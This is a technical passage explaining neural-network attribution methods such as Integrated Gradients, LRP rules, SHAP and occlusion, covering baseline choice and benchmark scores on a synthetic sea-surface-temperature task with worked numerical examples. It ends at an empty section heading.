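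In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives the same map as input times gradient. In practice, biases make the two maps differ.

The result depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the network uses ReLU activations. A sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, returns 0.5 for an input of zero and has a slope of about 0.25 there. The z rule replaces this slope with the ratio of output to input, which is about 50 at an input of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoids.

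The z rule must also include the bias in zⱼ. Leaving it out gives cell A the correct 3 in the three-cell network, but only because each hidden neuron there depends on a single cell. It also makes the map depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that always have the same output:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x = (3, 1), both networks return 1. If the z rule leaves out the biases, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. If it includes them, it gives (3, −1) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that break *implementation invariance*, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The z rule with biases meets this requirement in a ReLU network, because its attributions equal the input times the gradient, and the gradient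 depends only on the function.

#### The epsilon and gamma rules

Dividing by zⱼ is numerically risky when zⱼ is close to zero. The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

If ε is tiny, the result is nearly the same as under the z rule. Higgs and colleagues used 0.1, which is large enough to matter. A neuron with a weighted sum of 0.5 passes on 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the relevance it would pass on under the z rule, while one with a weighted sum of 5 passes on 98%, and the rest is lost. The rule is based on the assumption that weakly activated neurons should count for less, and it gives a smoother map.

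The *gamma rule* favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(w, 0) before dividing the relevance. With γ = 1, positive weights double, so the contributions to the three-cell network's output become 4, 2, −2 and 6, which add up to 10. The neuron for cell B gets −2/10 of the prediction, or −0.8 instead of −2. As γ approaches zero, the rule reduces to the z rule.

The gamma rule amplifies positive contributions by increasing positive weights, which works only if the activations those weights multiply aren't negative. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but the inputs to a climate network can be. For example, a positive weight on a cold anomaly makes a negative contribution, which the gamma rule would amplify if applied to the input layer.

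#### The alpha-1-beta-0 rule and the sign of the prediction

The *alpha-beta rule* separates the positive and negative amounts a neuron receives and gives them different weights, α and β, with α − β = 1. The popular choice of α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the negative amounts entirely:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the three-cell network, the positive amounts supplied to the output are 2, 1 and 3. Dividing the prediction of 4 in those proportions gives 2 to cell A, 2 to cell C and nothing to cell B. The map (2, 0, 2) still adds up to 4, but it omits cell B's negative contribution.

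Mamalakis and colleagues explain why this rule can never produce both signs on one map. The fraction in brackets is either zero or a positive number divided by a positive number, so each neuron can only pass on relevance of the same sign as its own. The output neuron's relevance is the prediction, so if the prediction is positive, every neuron in the layers below, down to the ocean cells, gets positive relevance or none. If the prediction is negative, no cell can have a positive attribution. A map that is red everywhere therefore shows that the network predicted a positive number, but not whether some regions lowered the prediction.

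The rule left out cell B, which opposed a positive prediction, but Mamalakis and colleagues found that it often includes such cells, with the wrong sign. They did not see this when they applied the rule to a linear model, and concluded that the error probably depends on the model's complexity.

One hidden layer is enough for the rule to give a positive attribution to an input that lowers the output. Suppose a network with two inputs computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₂), which equals x₁ − 2x₂ when both inputs are positive. At x = (4, 1) the output is 5 − 3 = 2, and the true contributions are 4 and −2. Only the first hidden neuron contributes positively, so the rule assigns it the whole relevance of 2, then divides this 4:1 between the inputs, giving 1.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂. The attribution to x₂ is positive because the rule discards the path through the second neuron, by which x₂ lowers the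 output. This can't happen in a linear model, which has only one path from each input to the output.

Higgs and colleagues note that ignoring negative amounts can be useful in classification, where a user may want only the evidence for a predicted class. It is less suited to climate regression, because a forecast temperature usually reflects a balance of warming and cooling influences.

#### Composite rules and Deep Taylor Decomposition

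A *composite rule* uses different LRP rules in different layers. Mamalakis and colleagues describe a version for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and then pass the result to fully connected layers. This version uses the z rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers. The z rule can give some neurons positive relevance and others negative relevance, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule then carries each sign down to the pixels. The map can therefore show both signs, while the lower layers avoid the noise that the z rule shares with the gradient. The method still requires only one forward and one backward pass. It is a practical recipe, with no formula for the contributions that it is meant to approximate.

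Another version adds a *flat rule* in the lowest layer or layers, where each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs. The resulting map is coarser and doesn't depend on the input values in those layers. The rule makes sense only in convolutional layers, where a neuron is connected to a small patch of the image. In a fully connected first layer, it would give every ocean cell the same attribution.

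*Deep Taylor Decomposition* starts from a different idea. For each neuron, it looks for a nearby *root point*, an input for which the neuron's relevance is zero, and uses the slope there to divide up the relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ at the root point) × (xᵢ − x̂ᵢⱼ)

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the value of input i at the root point for neuron j. In ReLU networks, Deep Taylor gives the same result as the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, so it also cannot show attributions of both signs. Deep Taylor is also defined only for positive predictions. This restriction rarely matters for image classification, but a network that forecasts temperature anomalies will often predict negative values, for which Deep Taylor cannot produce a map.

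### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a map, they answer the question of how much a cell adds when cells join one by one in random order. All cells start at the baseline and switch to their actual values in turn, and each gets the resulting change in the output. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

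Rᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of cells that doesn't include cell i, d is the number of cells, and v(S) is the output when only the cells in S have their actual values. The factorial fraction is the probability that exactly the cells in S come before cell i in a random order. In the three-cell function, adding a given cell changes the output by the same amount in every order, so the Shapley values are (3, −2, 3).

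An exact calculation requires the output for every possible set of cells, which means 2ᵈ sets for d cells. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs. The benchmark has 458 cells, which form about 10¹³⁸ sets. One alternative is to average over a random sample of cell orderings. This estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orderings.

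The formula also doesn't specify the output when some cells are "absent". The usual choice is to give them their baseline values, or to average over values from a set of real maps, regardless of the values of the other cells. Another is to use the expected output given the cells that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over real maps and taking the expected output give the same result only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring patches of ocean are not.

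SHAP is the name for a family of approximations. *KernelSHAP* turns the calculation into a regression:

1. Draw many random masks, each marking which cells keep their actual values and which return to the baseline.
2. Run the network on each masked map.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the mask, with one coefficient per cell. The coefficients are the attributions.

The fit weights each mask by (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where d is the number of cells, k is the number the mask keeps, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of d. Masks that keep almost all or almost none of the cells get the most weight because they come closest to isolating single cells. With 458 cells, the masks that keep one cell have about 115 times the total weight of those that keep 229. If the fit used every possible mask, the coefficients would be the exact Shapley values.

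KernelSHAP needs only the network's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients. The additive benchmark is unusually easy for it because the output of an additive function is exactly linear in the mask, so fewer than 500 suitable masks would be enough to recover all 458 contributions. A trained network is only approximately additive, and one with strong interactions would need many more masks.

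*DeepSHAP* uses the structure of the network instead. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the input and the baseline and then works backward. DeepLIFT uses each ReLU's average slope between the two runs, rather than its slope at the input as the gradient does. In the three-cell network, the weighted sum in ReLU(A − 0.5) goes from −0.5 to 0.5, while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 0.5. The average slope is 0.5, so cell A gets 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, which is correct. DeepSHAP averages these results over one or more baselines and takes a few passes for each.

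It assumes that combining the average slopes of separate neurons gives the Shapley values of the whole network. This isn't exact in general, even for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although Sarpong and Commey state that it is. The rainfall rule of the previous section, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is a counterexample. At x = (3, 1) the output is 3, and the Shapley values from a zero baseline are 2.5 and 0.5. In a single neuron that computes this rule, the weighted sum rises from −1 at the baseline to 3 and the output rises from 0 to 3, so DeepLIFT's average slope is 0.75 and the attributions are 2.25 and 0.75.

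Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, but it gives the most weight to copies close to the original. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LIME requires a lot of computation for inputs with many pixels and can miss an input's effect if the network's response is flat throughout the region LIME samples.

### When inputs interact

For the additive three-cell function, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the same correct attributions. The three methods no longer all give the same result when the effect of one input depends on another. The simplest example is the product f = x₁x₂ at x = (1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the output is 1.

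Integrated Gradients increases both inputs together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which averages ½ along the way, so each input gets ½. For Shapley values, the first input switched on adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each again gets ½. Input×Gradient multiplies an anomaly of 1 by a slope of 1, giving each input 1. Occlusion also gives each input 1, because setting either one to zero removes the whole output.

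The total is 1 for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values and 2 for Input×Gradient and occlusion. Occlusion's numbers are still accurate, since each gives the drop in output when one input returns to zero and the other stays. No pair of numbers could give the effect of every removal when added together, because removing both inputs lowers the output by no more than removing one. For an additive function, the contributions of any set of cells add up to the effect of removing that set. With an interaction this is impossible, because one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom, as Ancona and colleagues put it.

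Attribution methods can disagree even when their attributions add up to the output. For the function min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both add up correctly but differ at x = (1, 3). Along the straight path from zero, x₁ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the full output of 1. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

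| Method | Three-cell function at (1, 2, −1) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | (4, −2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, −2, 3) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (2.25, 0.75) |
| Occlusion | (3, −2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Shapley values | (3, −2, 3) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Output | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

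Integrated Gradients and Shapley values each have a theorem showing that they are the only method with certain desirable properties. The theorems don't conflict, because they cover different sets of methods. Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from the baseline to the input and always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Shapley values average over many paths, one for each order of switching on the inputs, so they fall outside that set. A researcher who cites either theorem has already chosen how to divide the effects of interactions among the inputs.

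When patches of ocean interact, the "true" attribution depends on how attribution is defined. Occlusion measures how much the output would change if one patch returned to normal and the rest stayed the same. Integrated Gradients divides the change in output among the patches as the whole pattern grows from nothing to full strength. Shapley values average each patch's effect over the orders in which the patches could appear.

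## Choosing the baseline

Even for an additive function, the correct attribution map for an input x depends on the baseline x̄, because the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x̄).

At x = (1, 2, −1), the three-cell function has an output of 4, and the true contributions from a zero baseline are (3, −2, 3). Suppose last month's map was (1, 1, −2), which gave an output of 8, and a forecaster wants to know why the forecast has fallen by 4. Cell A hasn't changed, so it contributes nothing. Cells B and C have each warmed by 1, with slopes of −1 and −3, so the true contributions from last month's baseline are (0, −1, −3). Cell A's contribution has vanished and cell C's has changed sign, although the function and the input are the same. Both answers are correct, because the first explains why the forecast is above normal and the second explains why it is lower than last month's.

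### One prediction and four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) write in *Carefully Choose the Baseline* that geoscientists who applied attribution methods typically didn't discuss the baseline. To show what difference it makes, they explained a single prediction four times.

The data came from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 with the climate model CESM2. All 80 have the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, but each has its own natural fluctuations, such as El Niño. Averaging over the simulations largely cancels the fluctuations and leaves the *forced* warming. The network received a 10,512-cell temperature map from one simulation for one year and had to predict that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it had to separate the forced warming from the fluctuations. The network was small,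 with hidden layers of eight and five ReLU neurons. After training on 70 simulations, it had a mean absolute error of about 0.068 °C on the other ten.

The network predicted 15.4 °C for the 2022 map from the 80th simulation, which was almost exactly right. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP because both let the user choose the baseline.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to divide up | Regions with the largest attributions |
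|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the attribution map addresses why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that the globe can't be at 0 °C because of the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. That conclusion seems stronger than the map supports, because tropical cells are about 25 °C away from zero, so even modest average slopes give them large attributions.

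Attributions with the 1850–1880 baseline answer a more useful question: which regions made the network estimate 1.3 °C of warming since the nineteenth century? The Himalayas stand out, though they didn't with the zero baseline. The high latitudes receive almost no attribution, despite warming strongly. The researchers suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to forced warming. They also phrase the question as which regions made 2022 warmer, which is a little misleading because Arctic warming does raise the global mean, even though this network hardly uses it.

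With 2025 as the baseline, the attributions explain why the network estimated 2022 to be 0.3 °C cooler. In the simulated 2025, the cycle of El Niño and La Niña was strongly active in the eastern tropical Pacific, so temperatures there differed a lot between the two years, but the attributions were small. A large temperature difference with a small attribution means that the average slope is close to zero, which is good evidence that the network had learned to ignore this fluctuation. The zero baseline would have hidden this, because it highlights many parts of the deep tropics that the other three baselines don't.

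For each baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the task being nearly linear. For a linear function with weights wᵢ, both methods give exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), so their agreement here is little evidence that they would agree on networks with strong interactions. Repeating the analysis with 12 hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results.

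### Baselines built into the method

Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP let the user choose an *explicit* baseline. Researchers typically consider zero neutral, so many people leave the baseline there, and Lee and colleagues also use it by default for the true contributions in their benchmark. Input×Gradient and LRP have an *implicit* baseline, fixed by the formula. The plain gradient needs no baseline because it doesn't divide a difference in output among the input features.

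Input×Gradient uses a baseline of zero in whatever units the data have. Zero represents the average climate for standardised anomalies, the freezing point of water everywhere for raw temperatures in degrees Celsius, and absolute zero everywhere for temperatures in kelvins.

The reference period for the anomalies also affects the attribution. Suppose a patch of ocean is at 20.0 °C and the network's slope there is 3. If the normal temperature is 19.5 °C, based on 1961–1990, the anomaly is 0.5 °C and Input×Gradient gives 1.5. If the normal is 20.2 °C, based on 1991–2020, the anomaly is −0.2 °C and the attribution is −0.6. The forecast can be the same in both cases, because changing the network's first-layer biases can offset the shift.

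Input×Gradient always assigns zero attribution to a cell whose input is zero, and Mamalakis and colleagues warn that LRP has the same limitation. If the tropical Pacific was very warm last year and is exactly normal now, its return to normal may be the whole reason this year's forecast is different, but neither method would attribute any of the difference to it.

One remedy for Input×Gradient is to multiply the slope by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ instead of xᵢ. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) write a linear model in this form, using a reference input for which the output is zero. In classification, an output of zero is a natural reference because it marks the boundary between two classes. A forecast temperature has no such boundary, so Letzgus and colleagues consider the choice of reference value crucial in regression and advise against applying classification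 methods unchanged. They warn that a poor choice lets coarse, uninteresting effects dominate the explanation, which arguably happened with the planet at 0 °C.

Choosing a reference output isn't enough, however, because many inputs can produce it. The formula 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives 1.3 at (0.1, 2) and zero at (0, 0), (−⅓, 2) and (0.1, −0.6). With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ gets 0.3 of the 1.3 and x₂ gets 1.0. With (−⅓, 2), x₁ gets all of it, and with (0.1, −0.6), x₂ does.

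#### What each LRP rule compares with

The baseline of LRP is harder to see. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced root points, which Higgs and colleagues use to work out the baseline behind each LRP rule. For example, a neuron that computes 3a₁ − a₂ has a value of 2 when both inputs equal 1.

| Rule | Reference values of a₁ and a₂ | Shares of the 2 |
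|---|---|---|
| z rule (LRP-0) | 0 and 0 | 3 and −1 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 2.4 and −0.4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | ⅓ and 1 | 2 and 0 |

The neuron's value is zero at all three references. The z rule moves both inputs to zero. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule lowers only a₁, the input that contributes positively, and leaves a₂ unchanged, so a₂ gets no share. The gamma rule lowers both, but a₁ by more. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference for each neuron. The z rule's reference is zero at every neuron, but for the other rules a scientist generally can't name a single ocean map as the baseline.

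#### Why methods must share a baseline

Two methods with different baselines can produce different maps even when both are correct. For the three-cell function, Integrated Gradients with last month's map as the baseline gives (0, −1, −3), while Input×Gradient gives (4, −2, 3). A reader who didn't know about the baselines would conclude that the methods disagree badly. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore insist on using the same baseline for every method in a comparison.

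The benchmark's ground-truth attributions must also use the same baseline as the methods being tested. The map (0, −1, −3) is exactly right for its own baseline, but its Pearson correlation with the zero-baseline contributions (3, −2, 3) is −0.19. A benchmark that mixed the two baselines would therefore give a perfect explanation a negative score.

### Baselines that never occur

A map of zero anomalies represents an ocean at its long-term average everywhere at once, which has never happened. In the synthetic benchmark, every cell has a variance of 1, so the squares of a map's 458 anomalies add up to 458 on average. For the zero map they add up to 0, and practically none of the million synthetic maps comes close to that. Along the path from zero to a real map, only the strength of the pattern changes. At 10% strength, however, the whole ocean is unusually close to its average, and the network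 has had almost no training on such maps.

Straight paths from the baseline to the input are worse for weather data. If a storm is over Ireland in the baseline and over Denmark in the input, the midpoint of the path has a half-strength storm over each country instead of one storm over the North Sea.

Recent work on weather models mostly still uses unrealistic baselines. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes the zero baseline of standardised inputs as a neutral atmospheric state, but zero here is the average of many weather maps, which has no storms or fronts. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the climatological mean of each variable as the baseline to explain how a network similar to GraphCast forecast Hurricane Laura. With 64 steps, the attributions accounted for 99.99% of the change in the forecast. This confirms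 that Integrated Gradients was calculated accurately, but an accurate calculation would give the right total for any baseline, however unrealistic.

They also ran deletion tests, in which the inputs that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did drive the forecast. But these tests probably favoured the method, because they replaced deleted inputs with the training mean, which is essentially the baseline Integrated Gradients had been given. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the replacement value can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. Replacing inputs with zero makes Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion optimal, while adding uniform random noise makes the gradient and Smooth Gradient optimal. In the two-cell formula at (0.1, 2), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 1.0.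 Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, which reverses the ranking.

*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining the Aurora weather model, uses a smoothed copy of the input as its baseline. This keeps the large-scale weather, so the attributions concern only the detail that smoothing removes. The resulting maps would therefore not be comparable with maps made using a climatological baseline. The tool also smooths only the variables the user selects, and combining smoothed winds with unsmoothed pressure may break the physical balance between them.

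SHAP also mixes cells from the input with cells from the baseline, and the resulting map is usually unrealistic even if both original maps are real. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that filling in absent inputs without regard to the others often creates impossible combinations, and that drawing each absent input separately makes this worse. Analysts in that study nevertheless rated the variant with separate draws as the clearest, so clarity is a poor guide to whether an explanation rests on realistic inputs.

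Another approach is to learn a better path. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the only acceptable way to divide up the difference along a given path is to add up the slopes, as Integrated Gradients does. This leaves the choice of path open. They use the path that a generative model follows in turning random noise into an image, and find the starting noise by running the model backwards from the image. The resulting maps were spatially coherent and did about as well in deletion tests as those of other path methods. But the method isn't an obvious solution for ocean maps, because the path still starts from noise and the images along it need not be realistic.

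Higgs and colleagues say it is unknown how much off-manifold inputs distort attributions in realistic Earth system models. They recommend grouping correlated inputs and using a realistic state as the baseline, such as a map from the training data, another member of a forecast ensemble, or an observed day with similar large-scale weather.

A real map also has unusual features that can distort the attributions, though. If the temperature network had relied on the tropical Pacific, the unusual conditions there in 2025 would have dominated that explanation. Averaging the attributions over several real baselines reduces this problem, but it isn't equivalent to using their mean as a single baseline. Suppose a cell's local function is |x|, so that warm and cold anomalies both raise the output. A cell at zero contributes nothing with a baseline of zero, but it contributes about −0.8 with baselines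 drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose mean is also zero, because |x| averages about 0.8 over those baselines. Comparing DeepSHAP, averaged over a sample of training maps, with Integrated Gradients from the mean map therefore breaks the rule about sharing a baseline.

### A procedure for choosing one

1. **State the question** in the form "why this prediction rather than that one?" For example, why is this winter's forecast warmer than last winter's?
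2. **Choose a realistic reference that fits the question**, and run the network on it. If the output makes no sense, the attributions won't either. A sensible output is only a minimum requirement, since the slopes along the path could still be wrong.
3. **Use the same reference for every method.** Integrated Gradients and SHAP accept it directly, and occlusion can replace cells with their baseline values instead of zeros. For Input×Gradient and the z rule, subtract the baseline from the inputs and adjust the first-layer biases so that the network's output stays the same. Other LRP rules keep their separate references for each neuron, so their differences from the other methods need cautious interpretation.
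4. **Derive the true contributions for that reference.** In the additive benchmark they are Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x̄ᵢ). If the baseline is one of the million synthetic maps, this is simply the difference between two entries in the `Cnt` array. For a set of baselines, subtract the average of their entries.
5. **Report the reference with every map**, including its units, the period used to calculate anomalies, and the network's output for it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, on the grounds that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline.

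## Scores on the sea surface temperature benchmark

With the baseline fixed at zero anomalies, every synthetic ocean map has one correct attribution map. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on these ocean maps, explained its predictions with eight methods and compared the results with the true contributions. A trained network never learns the known function F perfectly, although the worked examples so far assumed that it had. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the scores comes from the difference between the network and F.

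### The network and its fit

The network was fully connected, with six hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons and a single output neuron that returned a weighted sum. It had about 410,000 weights and biases. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on the first 900,000 maps by minimising the mean squared error, and used the last 100,000 to test both the predictions and the explanations. They only needed a network that predicted F very accurately, and don't argue that this design is the best for the task.

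The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the output's variance. On the test maps, R² was slightly above 0.99 for the network and 0.65 for a linear regression. An R² of 0.99 means the typical error is about a tenth of the output's standard deviation, because √0.01 = 0.1.

The network has to fit F this closely because the ground-truth attributions are derived from F, not from the network. If the fit were poor, a method that correctly explained the network could still score badly, because the network would have learned something other than F.

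The linear regression shows how much a poor fit can lower the score. For a linear model, Input×Gradient multiplies each coefficient by the cell's anomaly, which gives the cell's exact contribution to that model's output. These maps had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true contributions, entirely because the model fit poorly. Input×Gradient maps of the network averaged about 0.8.

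### Pattern correlation

These scores are *pattern correlations*, meaning the Pearson correlation across grid cells between an attribution map and the map of true contributions. If aᵢ is the attribution of cell i, cᵢ is its true contribution, and ā and c̄ are the averages over all cells, then

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)²]

The score is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, 0 if their patterns have no linear relation, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

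The three-cell function has true contributions of (3, −2, 3), which average 1.33, so the deviations from the average are (1.67, −3.33, 1.67). The gradient is (4, −1, −3), which averages zero, so its deviations are the same values. Multiplying the two sets of deviations cell by cell gives 6.67, 3.33 and −5, which sum to 5. The squared deviations add up to 16.67 for the true contributions and 26 for the gradient, so r = 5/√(16.67 × 26) = 0.24.

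| Method | Map | Sum of the map | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, −1, −3) | not meaningful | 0.24 |
| Input×Gradient | (4, −2, 3) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, −2, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 rule | (2, 0, 2) | 4 | 1 |

The last row is correct, even though the alpha-1-beta-0 map leaves out cell B's contribution of −2. The map still gets a perfect score because subtracting each map's average removes any constant offset. Multiplying the true contributions by 0.4 and adding 0.8 gives the map's values, (2, 0, 2).

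Pattern correlation also ignores the overall scale. The map (6, −4, 6) would score 1 even though it adds up to 8 instead of 4. A high score therefore supports statements about the pattern, such as that one region contributed more than another, but not statements about amounts, such as that the tropical Pacific contributed 0.4 °C of a 1.3 °C forecast. On a map of 458 cells, an offset too small to notice in any single cell can change the total a lot.

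The formula also gives the most weight to cells whose values are far from the map's average, so a few strong contributions can dominate the score. This is reasonable for finding the main source of a forecast, but less so for determining whether a part of the ocean has even a small effect.

### Scores over the test set

Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the pattern correlation for all 100,000 test maps and discussed two in detail, one with a positive prediction and one with a negative one.

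| Method | Map with prediction 0.0802 | Map with prediction −0.1383 | Average over test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.08 | 0.03 | near 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | −0.10 | 0.07 | near 0 |
| Input×Gradient | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | about 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| LRP, z rule | about 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |

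At most three of the four methods at the bottom of the table are distinct, because Input×Gradient and the z rule compute the same map in a ReLU network. The difference between their scores on the first map (0.8 and 0.82) must come from rounding or the software.

Mamalakis and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.8 as very high agreement. If the attributions and the true contributions both roughly follow bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.8 means that about one cell in five has the wrong sign, mostly cells with small contributions. At 0.55, the linear model's average, the share is nearly one in three. A map that scores 0.8 is therefore a good guide to the main regions behind a prediction but is unreliable for individual cells.

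#### Why the gradient scores zero

A perfect gradient should score near zero on this benchmark, although such a score would normally suggest that a method has failed. A cell's contribution is its anomaly times the average slope between zero and that anomaly. The anomalies in the synthetic maps are as likely to be negative as positive, and F's slopes were drawn independently of them. Where the slope is positive, warm anomalies raise the output and cold ones lower it, so the slope alone does not determine the sign of the contribution. Over many cells and maps, the correlation between slopes and contributions therefore averages about zero, even if every slope is exactly right.

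Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to researchers using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Reading a gradient map as a map of contributions is a clear example.

The benchmark scores do not show that the gradient measures sensitivity well. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the gradient and Smooth Gradient may be suitable for that purpose, but testing this would require comparing the two methods' maps with F's slopes. The public dataset includes the slopes, so the test would be easy. Smooth Gradient might do worse than the plain gradient on it, because noise as large as the anomalies mixes the slopes of several segments.

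### One map in detail

Test map number 979,476 has an output of 0.0660, and the network predicted 0.0802. The true contributions are positive mainly in the eastern tropical Pacific, the southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean, and negative in the Atlantic, mostly in the tropics. The output is small because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

The gradient and the contribution have opposite signs in several of these regions. The gradient is negative in the eastern tropical and southern Pacific and positive in the tropical Atlantic. Both maps can be right, because the contribution also depends on whether the water was warmer or colder than normal. The eastern Pacific was probably colder than normal, which raised the output because the gradient there is negative. The Atlantic was probably cold too, which lowered the output because the gradient there is positive.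 A scientist who read the gradient as a map of contributions would wrongly conclude that the Pacific had lowered this forecast and the Atlantic had raised it. The overall correlation between gradient and contribution is only slightly negative, at −0.08, so the two must have the same sign in many other places.

Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the z rule all correctly show the positive regions in the Pacific and Indian Oceans and the negative region in the Atlantic. They do so even though the network's error on this map was 0.0142, about a fifth of the output. When large contributions cancel, an error that is large relative to their total can still be small relative to the contributions themselves.

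The alpha-1-beta-0 rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition produced similar maps, with no negative attributions. Both maps showed the entire Atlantic as a positive contributor.

### How alpha-1-beta-0 and Deep Taylor fail

Both methods give every cell the same sign as the prediction, so this map could not contain negative attributions. The Atlantic is the more serious problem, because a user who knew about the missing signs might still read the map as showing only the regions that raised the output, and that would be wrong for the whole ocean.

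For a fairer test, Mamalakis and colleagues compared the two methods' maps with the absolute values of the true contributions, but the correlation was still only about 0.58.

To check whether the problem extended to the rest of the test set, they correlated the alpha-1-beta-0 maps with two altered versions of the truth, one with the negative contributions set to zero and one with absolute values. If the rule highlighted only cells that raise the output, the version without negative contributions should match better. The absolute values matched systematically better, so the rule seems to highlight influential cells whether they raise or lower the output.

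This is good evidence for positive predictions. For negative predictions, the test as Mamalakis and colleagues describe it would count against even a map that showed only the cells that lowered the output. For example, if the true contributions are (−3, 2, −3), the output is −4 and such a map would be (−3, 0, −3). Setting the negative contributions to zero leaves (0, 2, 0), which has a correlation of 1 with the map. They reversed the sign of the correlation whenever the prediction was negative, so the score would be −1. The absolute values of the contributions, (3, 2, 3), have a correlation of −1 with the map, which becomes a score of 1. The map would wrongly appear to mix signs. A fair test would set the positive contributions to zero when the prediction is negative.

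Deep Taylor's restriction to positive predictions also affected the test set. For test map 995,903, whose output is −0.1474, the network predicted −0.1383 and Deep Taylor returned no map. A forecast of anomalies is negative about as often as it is positive, so this restriction could rule out roughly half of all explanations. A user could reverse the weights of the output neuron and explain −f instead of f, but the map would still have only one sign. The assumption that no input counts against the prediction is doubtful outside climate science too, since Ancona and colleagues found that it did not hold in their image and text classification tasks.

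#### A possible reason for the mixed signs

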